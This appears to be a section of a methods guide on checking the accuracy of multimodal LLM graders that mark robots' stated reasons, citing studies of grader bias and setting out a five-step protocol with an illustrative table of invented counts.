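Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed only the visual details in correct answers, such as a colour or a count, and asked two small open models, acting as graders, to choose between the original and the altered version. The models chose wrongly 30.5% and 23.5% of the time. In more than half of these cases, the model read the picture correctly when asked about it directly, but failed to use what it had recognised when it was shown a plausible answer.

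These studies cover questions about pictures rather than robots' refusals, and some of the models are small or old. Stronger graders can do much better. In Cai and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected slightly more wrong answers when they came with explanations. But it still accepted about a third of the wrong answers that had explanations, so testers need to measure their chosen grader's accuracy before relying on it.

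### A protocol for grading reasons

The following steps apply the claim-by-claim marking scheme described earlier.

1. **Hide the robot's identity.** Shuffle the replies of all the robots together and remove their names. Include refusals of feasible commands, since a grader who knows that every command is impossible may accept any excuse. Hiding names does less for a model grader, because a preference for a style survives in the wording. Rewriting each claim in a bare form, such as "mug: blue", removes most of the style. The grader should also come from a different model family than the robot and the author of its training reasons.

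2. **Show the grader the scene facts.** These should come from the simulator or from measurements, and a program should check distances and object lists wherever it can. If a model has to work from a picture, ask it for the mug's colour before it receives the robot's reply. Don't highlight the object that the robot mentions. When Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object named in each answer, the rejection of wrong answers fell from 57.5% to 50.3%.

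3. **Measure errors separately for each type.** A grader may be excellent on colours and hopeless on reach. For each type of defect, the tester can take 50 accurate reasons and make a false copy of each by changing one fact, such as "blue" to "green". Marking all 100 gives *c* and *e* for that type. If the grader catches 45 of the 50 false reasons, the 95% interval for *c* is still about 79% to 96%. The planted errors should resemble the robot's real ones, or the rates won't carry over.

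4. **Double-mark a sample.** Two people should independently mark at least 50 real replies of each type, and settle their differences only after recording both sets of marks. For four types this takes under seven hours of marking in total. The model grader marks the same replies.

5. **Report the disagreements.** Publish how often the graders differed, which way, and on what type, along with the uncorrected scores. Accurate and inaccurate reasons need separate error rates, as Cai and colleagues recommend for right and wrong answers.

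A small table is enough for the last step. These invented counts are for 50 reasons about motion:

| | Model accepts the reason | Model rejects the reason |
|---|---|---|
| People accept it | 28 | 2 |
| People reject it | 9 | 11 |

People accept 60% of the reasons and the model accepts 74%. The averages differ by 14 points, but people and the model disagree on 22% of the replies, and the model accepts nine of the 20 reasons that people reject. Because of these errors, people should mark every motion reason, and the tester should use the model only for types of reason where it seldom accepts a false one.
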